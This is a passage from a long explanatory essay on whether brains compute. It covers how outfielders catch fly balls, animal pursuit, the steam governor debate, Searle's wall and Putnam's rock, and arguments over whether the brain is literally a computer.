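Epstein cites *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser, 1995), which proposed a different rule. It argued that people are poor at judging acceleration, so they probably couldn't follow Chapman's rule accurately enough. It also noted that fielders find balls hit straight at them harder to catch than balls hit to one side, which would be odd if sideways motion only made the task more complicated.

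McBeath and colleagues suggested that fielders run so that the ball's image travels in a straight line, which they called the linear optical trajectory. Seen through a camera on the fielder's head, the ball would start at home plate, where the batter stands, and climb along a slanting line against the background. If the tangent of its upward angle is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 at successive moments while the tangent of its sideways angle is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the image is always 2.5 times as far up as across, so its path is straight. If the path starts to bend towards the ground, the fielder needs to get more directly under the ball. People are very good at seeing whether a line is curved, so this rule replaces a hard judgement about time with an easy one about shape.

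Their evidence came from two small experiments, each with two college students who had some outfield experience. In one, a camera on a tower filmed the students running 2 to 15 metres to catch balls launched from about 50 metres away. The researchers analysed 28 catches, setting aside three balls launched straight at the fielder. About 71% of the running paths curved and 75% varied in speed as the new rule predicted. Only 3% showed the constant speed that the researchers expected from cancelling acceleration.

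In the other experiment, the students ran with a camera on one shoulder. Across 27 catches, a straight line typically accounted for 96% of the variation in the image's path. Steady growth, which Chapman's rule requires, typically accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the upward tangent. The data therefore fitted both rules, and McBeath and colleagues argued that fielders achieve the steady growth by keeping the line straight.

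In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested these accounts against each other. According to Brown University (2010), where they did the research, eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore head-mounted displays and chased virtual balls in a space 40 feet square. Under every account, players would catch normal balls by running along similar paths, so the researchers made the balls' flight physically impossible by altering it in mid-air. The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation, but not the straight-line rule or prediction from a mental model of the flight.

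*The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* makes a related criticism of the straight-line rule. Supporters of the rule had taken fielders' movements in a later study as evidence for it, but the balls in that study also gave the cue that sends a fielder backwards under Chapman's rule. Epstein therefore probably chose the wrong rule, though his broader point that fielders needn't predict the landing point held up well. An eye-tracking experiment in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* also supports that point. People running for tennis balls watched the ball almost all the way, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had worked out the landing point early.

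Warren said that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation" to predict the landing point. This is a much weaker claim than Epstein's, which is that catching a ball is "completely free" of computation.

### When the ball is out of sight

Chapman's rule requires fielders to watch the ball, but they sometimes make catches after looking away. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a ball hit deep to centre field, ran towards the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Brown University's account suggests that luck may have helped. The rule also doesn't determine whether a ball is within reach, which fielders often need to judge. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that fielders don't judge this from optical acceleration and their own top speed.

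Eye movements give more direct evidence of prediction. In 2013 Gabriel Diaz and colleagues had people hit a virtual ball with a racquet after it bounced. Before the bounce, the players moved their eyes to a place the ball would soon pass through. When the researchers changed the ball's bounciness, the players learned to look in the right place for the new bounce. They could not see how bouncy the ball was as it fell, so they must have used something they had learned from earlier bounces.

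Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, hid a simulated baseball for the last 750 to 1,250 milliseconds of its flight while 24 people tried to intercept it with a mouse cursor. In some trials the ball moved as if gravity had vanished or doubled, and people saw half a second of this motion before the ball disappeared. People who had not seen such balls before made the errors expected if they had assumed normal gravity, but those who had already practised with the whole flight visible adjusted for the altered motion. When the ball stayed visible throughout, people seemed to combine prediction with continuous correction.

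Something similar happens when people steer. *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* reports an experiment in which people followed a series of markers that appeared one at a time along a path. When a marker failed to appear, they still looked at the place where it should have been, although other markers were visible. Control that depends only on current visual input does not explain this. The paper describes a hybrid possibility, in which people use current input when they can and a model when they can't.

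### Delays, and whether they require a model

Many scientists also believe in internal models because nerves are slow. An internal model is a process in the nervous system that mimics how the body or its surroundings behave, so that it can anticipate changes before sensory signals about them arrive. Fast movements seem to need one because signals from the eyes are out of date by the time they affect the muscles. A similar delay in a shower with a long pipe can lead someone to keep turning up the heat while the water is still cold, until it is scalding.

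Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, defends Gibson against this argument. Most models of reaching for an object use the distance between hand and target. Bingham's model instead uses time-based information, similar to Lee's time to contact, and adjusts the movement in proportion to it. In simulations, the movement remained stable despite realistic delays, without an internal model. Delays alone therefore don't prove that internal models exist, though the simulations don't show that people reach in this way.

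*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025), which changed gravity in virtual reality, is the most direct challenge to the optical rules for fielders. Its model starts from the size of the ball's image. A football 0.22 metres wide that fills an angle of 0.0055 radians must be 40 metres away. If the line of sight to it is climbing at 0.4 radians a second, the ball is rising at 16 metres a second. If *g* is 10 m/s², it will rise for 1.6 seconds and fall for another 1.6, landing after 3.2 seconds. Similar steps give the landing place. The model repeats these calculations as the fielder runs, correcting its prediction each time.

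Twelve people each tried to intercept 900 balls, and the researchers could analyse the results of eleven. The simulated gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger, and the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. When gravity was stronger, people tended to move away from the ball, whereas an optical rule like the one Fink and colleagues supported implied that they should move towards it. The optical rule couldn't reproduce this pattern even after Aguado and López-Moliner gave it extra adjustable parameters. Their own model could reproduce it if people gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 19% and the simulated gravity the rest. With that weighting, people ran as if gravity were about 8% stronger when it was 10% stronger.

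Under normal gravity the two models predict almost the same paths, so the result need not conflict with the 2009 study. But every ball landed three metres from where the person started, and nobody got feedback on their catches, so fielders might behave differently on a long run. People's behaviour suggests that gravity affects how they run, but it is less clear what in the brain takes account of it. Aguado and López-Moliner think changes in the ball's image could indicate the strength of gravity without the brain representing Earth's gravity internally.

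### Dragonflies, flies and fish

Biologists have had the same argument about animals that catch moving prey. Dragonflies seemed likely to use a simple rule of keeping the direction to the prey constant, as some guided missiles do. Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues tested this in a study published in December 2014. They put reflective markers on dragonflies' heads, bodies and wings and filmed them chasing fruit flies or a bead moved by pulleys.

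HHMI reports that the dragonflies made large turns even when the prey flew steadily, lining up their bodies with its path so that they could seize it from below. Each turn would have swept the prey's image across the eye, but the dragonfly's head turned at the same time, keeping the image in the sharpest part of its vision. The head moved too soon to be reacting to the sweep, so the nervous system must have anticipated the effect of the body's own turn. The dragonfly then used vision to respond to the prey's unexpected movements.

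The head movements are good evidence of anticipation, but less clear evidence that the dragonfly has a detailed inner picture of the chase. If the command to turn the body also drives the head the other way, a fairly simple connection could explain much of the anticipation. Mischiati and colleagues argue that the dragonfly uses more than this, including a model of the prey's motion. The review *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* notes that the flight paths alone fit several guidance rules about equally well, which is why the head movements matter so much.

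Other predators may catch prey without predicting its motion. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, reconstructed the flights of robber flies and killer flies and found that a simple feedback rule explained them, in which the fly turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to its prey is changing. But *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* concludes that fish probably make separate forecasts of their own motion and their prey's. Whether catching requires prediction seems to depend on the species and the task, so each case needs its own experiment.

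### When following a rule is the best plan

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher that does a great deal of computing. It estimates where it and the ball are, and how uncertain that estimate is. It plans the rest of its run to minimise a combination of missing the ball, being uncertain and using energy. It takes the first step of the plan, looks again and replans.

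They then gave it a task from an experiment on people, with a ball that flew 15 metres in three seconds and landed about six metres away. Nobody had programmed Chapman's rule into the catcher, but as it ran, the upward tangent of the ball's image grew steadily. The image also moved in a nearly straight line, as McBeath and colleagues' rule requires. The catcher followed the rules about as precisely as people do.

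When the ball flew too far overhead for the catcher to reach it by running backwards, the catcher turned away, sprinted, and then looked back for the ball. The rules no longer described the catcher's path. Belousov and colleagues also varied the catcher's reaction time and the reliability of its predictions. It ran straight for the landing point when its reactions were slow and its predictions reliable, but kept turning to look when its predictions were less reliable.

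These simulations weaken an inference both sides have made, that a fielder whose path fits Chapman's rule is following it. The fielder may instead be predicting and replanning all the time. Fink's impossible ball flights are strong evidence against a single prediction at the start, but weaker evidence against a prediction that the fielder keeps revising.

Belousov and colleagues explain why the catching rules work so well when a fielder can watch the ball, but they don't show that fielders solve optimisation problems. They place their explanation at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system achieves and why. Fielders could have learned the rules through practice, without any planning, just as a child can learn to balance a bicycle without solving the equations of motion.

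### The steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the best-known argument that control needs no computation in his 1995 article "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" His example is a device that James Watt adapted for steam engines in the 1780s to keep a factory's flywheel turning at a constant speed as the steam pressure changed and workers connected and disconnected machines.

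Van Gelder first imagines how a programmer might solve the problem. A device would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and then how far to move the throttle valve, move the valve, and start again. This device would use representations of speed and pressure and follow an algorithm.

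Watt's governor has a vertical spindle, which the flywheel turns. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball on the end. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. The arms are connected to the throttle valve, so when they rise they reduce the steam and the engine slows. When the engine slows too much, the arms drop and let in more steam. The governor has no separate steps of measuring, calculating and adjusting, since it all happens at once.

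Van Gelder argues that the governor therefore computes nothing, and that the angle of the arms doesn't represent the engine's speed. The arms and the speed continuously change each other, and equations that describe this mutual change capture the relationship better than saying that one represents the other. Van Gelder suggests that brains, bodies and surroundings may be connected in the same way. Chapman's fielder fits this suggestion, because the ball's image changes how the fielder runs and running changes the image.

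The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arms do represent the speed. Once the governor has settled, the speed determines the arms' angle. If each arm is half a metre long and hangs from the centre of the spindle, it sits at 37 degrees from the vertical at about 47 turns a minute, and at 56 degrees at about 57 turns. Watt connected the arms to the valve because their angle varies with the speed.

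Representations, on the usual definition, can also be wrong. If a rusty hinge holds the arms down while the engine runs fast, the valve lets in steam as though the engine were running slowly. Bechtel's supporters can say that the arms misrepresent the speed, while van Gelder's can call this a mechanical fault. A similar disagreement arises over the moth that dives away from a loudspeaker.

### What the fielder still needs

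A fielder using Chapman's rule doesn't need to represent the landing point, the ball's speed or the force of gravity, but something in the fielder still has to respond to the ball's image. No single glance shows whether the tangent's growth is speeding up, because that depends on how the image changes over time. The nervous system must therefore combine what the eyes receive now with some trace of what they received a moment ago, and the result must affect the legs. This is information processing in Shannon's sense, since the fielder's steps depend on a signal that reduces uncertainty about which way to run.

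Catching may also involve a representation. If some group of neurons fires faster when the growth speeds up, and the fielder runs back because of it, the case is very like the moth's ear as Maley describes it. Whether this counts as computation depends on the definition, though one broad enough to include analogue machines would probably count it. McLeod and Dienes write that catching may involve "learning an algorithm that links visual information to running speed", but the word "algorithm" is doubtful because an algorithm can describe a fielder who never carries out its steps one by one, just as it can describe the motion of the planets.

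Epstein's example is therefore strong evidence against the theory that a fielder simulates the ball's whole flight and runs to the predicted landing point. But it is weak evidence against information processing in general, because many scientists who accept that brains compute would also accept that a fielder follows a simple control rule.

Catching a ball is also a very favourable example for critics of computational accounts. The ball is in view for most of the task, and its image changes in step with what the fielder needs to achieve. Much of what people do involves things they can't currently see. People drew kitchens 11 minutes after the photographs had gone, and someone planning a holiday compares journeys that nobody has made yet. Tolman's rats also headed for food they couldn't see. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry",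 because they involve things that are absent, imaginary or too abstract to produce any distinctive pattern in the light.

Ecological psychologists don't accept that these cases are beyond their approach, and Wilson and Golonka discuss how to extend their procedure to language. This is difficult because the sound "dog" has no physical link to dogs like the one between a ball's image and its flight. The connection depends on what each listener has learned, and a French speaker may hear the same sound without thinking of a dog. An account of language therefore has to explain how past experience lets a sound affect what people do about dogs they can't see.

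## Could anything at all be called a computer?

Whether a running fielder computes depends on how broadly someone defines computing. On some definitions, planets, rocks and walls compute too. If those definitions were right, "the brain computes" would be true, but we would learn nothing about brains from it.

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. Some thinkers, such as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, present it as a discovery about the universe. John Searle and Hilary Putnam instead used a similar view to argue that the usual idea of computation cannot explain the mind, because it applies to everything.

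### The bouncing ball

Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, considers three things people could mean by saying that a ball bouncing to rest is "all computation". The first is only that it is useful to describe the ball's later positions as results calculated from its present state. Müller calls this a metaphor and does not object to it. The second is that such a calculation completely explains the bouncing, and the third is that the bouncing is nothing but computing. He treats the last two as theories and thinks both fail.

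Gears and transistors can do the same sum, so the sum alone doesn't determine what is physically happening. If physical processes were nothing but computations, a complete computer model of a hurricane would be a hurricane, because any two processes that carried out the same computation would be the same physical process.

The milder theory has trouble because one process can fit several computations. Müller gives the string 000110111001 and supposes that the first eight digits are four pairs of inputs and the last four are the outputs. So 00 gives 1, 01 gives 0, 10 gives 0 and 11 gives 1. He says we might guess that this is addition, which works if 0 stands for one, 1 stands for zero, and the process drops the carry. Read in the usual way, the same process checks whether two digits match, and the string doesn't determine which of the two computations it is.

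Müller also points out that anyone who says everything is a computer has to explain what it would take for something not to be one. Otherwise no observation could count against the view.

### A wall that runs a word processor

In the 1990 address, Searle separates three questions. One is whether the mind is a program. He says no, because programs are defined by the form of their symbols, while thoughts are about things. Another is whether a computer could simulate the brain, which he thinks it obviously could. The third, and the subject of the address, is whether the brain is a digital computer. He argues that this question has no clear sense, much like asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book, so he doesn't answer it with a no.

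Searle's argument depends on syntax, meaning which symbol is which and what the rules do with them, regardless of what they mean. Engineers can build the parts of a computer from almost anything. The philosopher Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but they have to produce a particular physical effect, which is why nobody makes one out of pigeons. According to Searle, a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s.

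Searle concludes, first, that any large enough object runs any program. The wall behind him, he says, is running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. He also concludes that syntax is something people assign to things, not a physical feature like mass. Similarly, an object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it as one.

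Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He thinks the second conclusion would hold under any such definition, so the two conclusions need separate answers.

### Putnam's rock

Searle asserted without proof that the wall contains the right pattern, but Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996) restates the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

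Putnam starts from the claim that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because outside influences keep changing it. Suppose a rock in the sun warms by a tenth of a degree each minute, and an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If the automaton starts in A, its first four states are A, B, A, B.

| Minute | Temperature of the rock | State of the rock | Step of the automaton |
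|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0–20.1 °C | s1 | A |
| 2 | 20.1–20.2 °C | s2 | B |
| 3 | 20.2–20.3 °C | s3 | A |
| 4 | 20.3–20.4 °C | s4 | B |

We can define a physical state *a* as "s1 or s3" and a physical state *b* as "s2 or s4". During these four minutes the rock was in *a*, then *b*, then *a*, then *b*. Whenever it was in *a*, it went on to *b*, just as the automaton goes from A to B. So the rock has apparently run the automaton. Grouping the rock's states differently would match it to an automaton that goes A, B, C, A, and the method works for any automaton of this kind over any length of time.

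Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1 or s3" is not a real state of the rock, because it is hard to say precisely which groupings are natural. It is also odd that whoever writes the table must already know the automaton's steps. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* illustrates this by replacing the rock with a list of whole numbers. If we match step 1 of any computation to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2 and so on, then by Putnam's reasoning the list runs the computation. Like the list, the rock only supplies something different to match to each step.

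### What the rock would have done

Chalmers's main reply is that running an automaton involves more than passing through the right states once. The system must also be one that would move from any given state to the correct next one. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock would have cooled, and the table would no longer have matched. The rock also has nothing corresponding to automaton states that didn't come up during those four minutes.

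Chalmers then admits that a defender of Putnam can repair both faults. Suppose the object contains a reliable clock and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. The clock ticks through its states whatever the weather, so clouds no longer disrupt the sequence, and the dial's other settings can stand for the automaton's states that didn't come up. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no inputs. He concludes that such automata are too trivial to describe a mind, since each can only run through a fixed sequence.

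The rock fails when the automaton has inputs. Suppose the automaton should switch between A and B at each tap and otherwise stay where it is, as a lamp with a push button does. If someone taps the rock at the end of each of the first three minutes, the automaton should go A, B, A, B, and the table still fits. But if the person had skipped the second tap, the automaton should have stayed in B for the third minute. The rock would still have warmed into s3, which the table matches to A. The lamp passes because its button affects what it does next.

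A defender of the claim that anything can be called a computer could look for an object on which every tap leaves a permanent mark, so that different inputs lead to different states. Chalmers grants that an object with a complete record of its inputs and a dial would implement every automaton with the same input-output behavior. He finds this result hard to accept. One machine might answer 0 to every number, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. With a record and a dial, the first machine would count as performing the second's computation.

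Chalmers responds by requiring the automaton's states to have parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require. An object could still meet these conditions if every region recorded the whole previous state, but with three parts it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition would wrongly count such an object as implementing the automaton, but no such object could exist in practice.

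*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements an automaton's trace, meaning the states the automaton passes through on one particular run. Chalmers had already accepted that traces are easy to find, and he is more convincing that a trace is not enough for computation. A broken calculator that always shows 56 gives the right answer to 7 × 8, but it isn't multiplying. Whether a trace could be enough for consciousness is a separate and harder question.

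His reply also affects what counts as evidence about brains. A recording of neurons during one task is only a trace of what they did. Tonegawa's group used light to force a circuit into a state and then watched what followed. Experiments like this provide evidence of what the circuit would do in other circumstances.

### Systems with a function

Chalmers denies that the wall implements a word processor, but on his account every object still implements some trivial automaton, if only one with a single state. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account is stricter. It defines a computing system as a mechanism, an organised set of parts, whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. The vehicles are whatever the mechanism operates on, such as voltages in a circuit or perhaps trains of spikes in a brain. The rule relates inputs, sometimes together with the mechanism's internal state,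 to outputs. The process must also be medium independent, meaning that other materials could carry it out.

On this account, the rock and the wall are not computers because they have no function, and a computer's function is to manipulate vehicles. The solar system is not a computer for the same reason, although its motions follow exact laws. A stomach has a function, but it is not a computer because digestion is not medium independent. Slide rules and digital computers do count as computers, and so do brains if the pattern of spikes is what matters, whether or not the spikes represent anything.

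The account also explains how a machine can compute incorrectly. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 because of a faulty circuit is computing badly. If computing only meant matching some table, the faulty calculator would be correctly computing some other function, and so would every other broken machine. A rock cannot compute badly because there is nothing it is supposed to do.

Dehghani and Caterina (2022), in *Physical Computing*, object that the account gets its results by appealing to purposes (teleology). If purposes are merely something observers attribute to things, Searle's second conclusion follows again.

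### Droplets that remember

Nima Dehghani, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is trying to define physical computation through a system's dynamics instead. The work was the subject of a podcast on 18 November 2026, The Transmitter's *What makes computation possible in brains?* (2026). The definition itself appears in a July paper, *Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026). Let *x* be a physical state, *F* what physics does to it in one step, Π the reading of a physical state as an abstract one, such as "on" or "off", and *G* the abstract rule. The system follows the rule if

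Π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(Π(*x*))

For the left side, we let the physics run and then read off the result, while for the right side we read the initial state and then apply the rule. For a lamp with a working button, both routes give the same answer.

Putnam's rock also satisfies the equation during its four minutes, so Dehghani adds a requirement about noise. The physical states that stand for different symbols must differ enough that small disturbances don't turn one into another, and the transitions must stay reliable. The temperature ranges in the rock's table touch, so a slight draught could turn an A into a B. Dehghani therefore denies that a thrown rock computes its own path. Billiard balls can compute, but only when they are laid out so that their collisions carry out logical operations.

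Dehghani's main example is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that fade slowly, so the surface holds a trace of the droplet's path. The slope of the surface under the droplet pushes it along. In 2016 Stéphane Perrard, Emmanuel Fort and Yves Couder shifted the timing of the bounces relative to the waves by half a cycle. This reversed the push, and the droplet retraced its path while its new waves cancelled the old ones. They called the system a "wave-based Turing machine".

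Dehghani agrees that the droplet writes, reads and erases a physical memory, but denies that it is an autonomous computer. Nobody has identified a set of distinct states and a rule that the droplet reliably follows. In addition, the experimenters, not the droplet, decided when to make the shift. To be autonomous, the system would need some internal state that selected the next operation, for example through a detector that triggered the shift whenever the waves grew too strong.

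Dehghani accepts that even a device that merely flips back and forth can pass this test. The test sets conditions for computing but gives no method for finding the right way to read a system's states, which is most of the difficulty with a brain. It does suggest experiments, though. For example, waves of activity travel across the cortex, and some researchers suspect that they compute. Dehghani says that evidence for this would include showing that changes in a wave's timing, direction or speed alter what the neurons it reaches do next. *Connectomes, Dynamics, and the Algebra of Computation* (Dehghani, 2026), a post from August, turns to small looping circuits that recur in the brain. According to The Transmitter, the idea is that combining such circuits in the right way can create new computations.

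### Who is the user?

None of this directly answers Searle's second conclusion. A laptop's user interprets its voltages as words and numbers, and Searle asks who the brain's user is. In David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, the brain builds a description of the scene, which Searle says somebody must then read. Supposing that a little person in the head reads it is the homunculus fallacy, because we would then have to explain how that person sees.

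Daniel Dennett answered by giving the little person's job to simpler and simpler parts. A machine can multiply 6 by 8 by repeated addition, add by converting to binary, and handle binary with switches too simple to need intelligence. Searle replies that even at the simplest level, somebody must interpret the switches' positions as 0s and 1s. Otherwise, he says, the brain computes only in the sense that a nail computes how far to go into the board.

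Dennett's answer removes the need for an intelligent reader, and the remaining demand for an interpreter seems mistaken. In *Re: Searle: Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2001), a reply to a student, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad points out that the genetic code was already a code before biologists deciphered it, when cells were using it to make proteins. It needs no outside interpreter because it is connected to machinery that acts on it. Harnad thinks neural codes could work in the same way, since they move muscles. Dehghani's condition for autonomy also requires that a state matter through its effects inside the system, not through an observer's interpretation of it.

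The chemistry of a DNA triplet doesn't by itself determine which amino acid a cell will add. That depends on adapter molecules, which biologists have altered so that cells add a different amino acid for the same triplet. Searle can answer that this is only chemistry and that the word "code" adds nothing, but we can't know what a triplet does in the cell without knowing how the cell uses it.

Functions can probably be fixed without an observer too. In the 1990 address Searle takes it as a plain fact that hearts pump blood, but he later argued that calling this the heart's function depends on us, because hearts also make a thumping noise and we single out the pumping only because we value life. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan instead single out the pumping because animals have hearts today as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping blood, while the noise did nothing to help. That is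 true whether or not anyone values life. Awkwardly, this view implies that an exact copy of a brain, formed by accident, would have no history and therefore no functions, so on the mechanistic account it wouldn't compute. Piccinini, working with Corey Maley, avoids this by tying functions to what a part regularly contributes to goals such as survival.

Evolution may establish that a circuit has a function without establishing exactly what its firing represents. If the circuits in a moth's ear have the function of helping it escape bats, then the moth makes a mistake when it dives away from a loudspeaker playing ultrasound, whether or not anyone is watching. But loud ultrasound at night nearly always came from bats in the moth's evolutionary past, so that history fits "bat nearby" and "loud ultrasound" about equally well as descriptions of what the firing represents.

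A description that depends on an observer needn't be arbitrary. Whether something is a chair depends on people, but a puddle can't be a chair because nobody can sit on it. Chalmers similarly argues that although a system usually implements several automata and an observer can choose which to describe, whether it implements a given one is an objective matter. How an animal uses the output can narrow the choice. If Müller's process occurred in a brain, and an output of 1 made the animal stop searching because it had found a match, then "checks whether two things match" would describe the process better than "adds".

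Searle's more lasting point is that a program catching balls or recognising faces as people do isn't by itself evidence that the brain follows the same steps. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, yet nobody concludes that typewriters run word-processing programs. Anyone who claims that the brain follows a program's steps has to identify the physical states that correspond to those steps, and show that changing those states changes what happens next in the way the program predicts.

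## Is the brain literally a computer?

Even if brains compute and walls don't, it may be wrong to call a brain a computer. A slide rule computes, but few people would call it a computer. Three articles published in 2022 gave different answers because they defined "computer" differently. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and artificial intelligence, wrote that the brain is literally a computer. Brette replied that it isn't. Maley rejected both definitions and argued that the brain probably is a computer, though not a digital one.

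### A machine that could compute anything

Richards and Lillicrap start from how computer scientists use the word "computer". Computer scientists don't apply it to every physical thing that carries out a computable function. A thrown ball does so, since anyone who needed to plot a parabola could throw a ball and track it, but they don't call the ball a computer. They do speak of analogue, quantum and DNA computers, which work very differently from a laptop, and they don't seem to mean it as a metaphor.

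Richards and Lillicrap think these machines have generality in common. Leonard Adleman, who solved a small mathematical problem with strands of DNA in 1994, ended his paper by imagining a general-purpose computer made from one large molecule and some enzymes. A ball, by contrast, can only trace its own flight. Richards and Lillicrap therefore define a computer as physical machinery that could, in theory, compute every computable function. "In theory" sets aside limits of time, memory and energy. A laptop is still a computer even though it could never finish counting the primes below a sufficiently large number.

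They argue that brains meet this definition. Brains are physical systems. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program a laptop can run, one step at a time, as Turing's clerk does. Without paper, the person would only run out of memory sooner. Artificial neural networks can also compute any computable function, and real neural circuits can presumably do at least as much as these simplified imitations.

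In everyday use, by contrast, a computer is a manufactured device that processes its inputs in sequence and stores discrete symbols in memory. Brains do a great many things at once, and they control bodies whose movements keep changing what the senses receive. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that brains are literally computers in one sense but very little like computers in the everyday sense. They call the dispute a matter of semantics, and suggest that researchers say which sense they mean and move on to asking what type of computer the brain is.

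Few scientists dispute that brains are physical. The pencil-and-paper argument is also sound, but it applies only to people who have learned to follow written instructions, not to babies or cats. So the claim that brains in general are computers rests mostly on a comparison with artificial networks that dates back to 1943.

### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) imagined neurons that either fire or don't. A neuron fires when enough of its inputs have just fired, unless an inhibitory input has fired as well. Every signal takes one time step to cross a synapse, and the connections never change.

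For any net of such neurons without loops, they showed how to write a logical expression for each neuron, stating which earlier firings make it fire. They also proved that they could construct a net to satisfy any expression built from "and", "or", "and not" and "one step earlier". The method covers every logical function except those that would require a neuron to fire when nothing else had.

McCulloch and Pitts use an illusion as their example. A cold object that touches the skin only for a moment can feel hot, while one that stays there feels cold. In their net, a "heat" neuron fires if the skin's heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. A "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. If the cold receptor fires only at step 1, the heat neuron fires at step 4 and the cold neuron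 stays silent. If the cold receptor fires at steps 1, 2 and 3, the cold neuron fires at steps 3 and 4, and the heat neuron fires at step 6, after the cold object has gone. McCulloch and Pitts did not claim that the brain contains this net, and pointed out that other nets could produce the same illusion.

The proof shows that very simple parts can be combined to carry out almost any logical function, but each function needs a different net.

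McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net with a tape and the means to read and move it could compute whatever a Turing machine can, and that without the tape it could compute only some of those things. They called this "easily shown", but Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that they didn't prove it, and that McCulloch later told a colleague that the nets could compute any computable number. Many writers have repeated the mistake of saying that McCulloch and Pitts showed nets to be as powerful as Turing machines.

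The logician Stephen Kleene later showed that the nets can do considerably less alone. Suppose a net of ten neurons has to check whether a series of taps on the left is followed by the same number on the right. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. To compare the two series, the net has to be in a different pattern after each possible number of taps on the left. If there are 1,025 possible numbers, at least two of them must lead to the same pattern, and the net can't tell them apart. A laptop has the same limitation, but its memory is so large that the limit rarely matters.

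Richards and Lillicrap can rely on a stronger result. In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a single network of 886 units with fixed connections can simulate a universal Turing machine. It receives the program as input, so it needs no rewiring for each new task. But it stores the tape's contents in the digits of its units' activity, which must therefore be extremely precise. In the simplest version of such a scheme, storing 20 binary digits requires precision of about one part in a million. Von Neumann estimated that firing rates are accurate to two or three decimal places, which is enough for only seven to ten binary digits.

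*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), which Maley co-wrote, generalises the point. In a machine that works with continuous quantities, precision plays the role that memory plays in a Turing machine. Analogue machines that could tolerate small disturbances would compute exactly what Turing machines can. A brain could therefore be analogue and still meet Richards and Lillicrap's definition. However, *Universal Analog Computation* (2025) distinguishes four senses in which analogue machines may be called "universal", and the ability to simulate every Turing machine is only one of them.

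### A machine that takes instructions

In *Brains as Computers*, Brette objects that the phrase "in theory" obscures the most important part of the definition. For any computable function, somebody could wire parts from an unlimited heap of electronic components into a circuit that computes it, but the heap isn't a computer. To make it one, we would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit when a user gives it instructions. Brette therefore defines a computer as something programmable, meaning that its behavior follows explicit instructions set in advance. Like the heap, neurons don't count as a computer just because they could compute anything if somebody connected them suitably.

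Engineers who try to make computers out of neural networks draw the same distinction. *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Turing completeness (the ability in principle to compute whatever a Turing machine can) and universal programmability as separate requirements for a complete "neural computer". A network can belong to a family that is universal in theory and still be very hard to instruct. The paper's early prototypes are networks that generate video of a computer's screen as it responds to commands. The one that imitates a command line draws the text convincingly, but it passed only 4% of the tests of symbolic computation at first, and 83% after the researchers rewrote the prompts.

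If the brain is programmable, somebody or something must program it. Wilder Penfield, the neurosurgeon who mapped the brain's sensory and motor areas, held that the brain is literally a computer and that the mind, which he took to be separate, programs it. Few neuroscientists today accept a separate mind, so those who think the brain is programmable need another explanation of what programs it.

Brette rejects the idea that evolution programmed the brain. He argues that the genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but doesn't specify the strengths of synapses or even contain a map of the brain. Programming also means writing instructions to achieve a goal, whereas evolution selects among random changes and has no goal. This point is central to his new book, *The Brain, In Theory*, where he denies that the brain is a "biological computer" because nobody engineered living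 things, in the sense of using knowledge to build them to a plan.

The brain's ability to learn doesn't show that it programs itself, because a program can be changed arbitrarily, whereas learning follows its own rules. A cat, for example, can't teach itself chess. Someone with complete control over the cat's synapses might be able to make it play, but that person would be the programmer.

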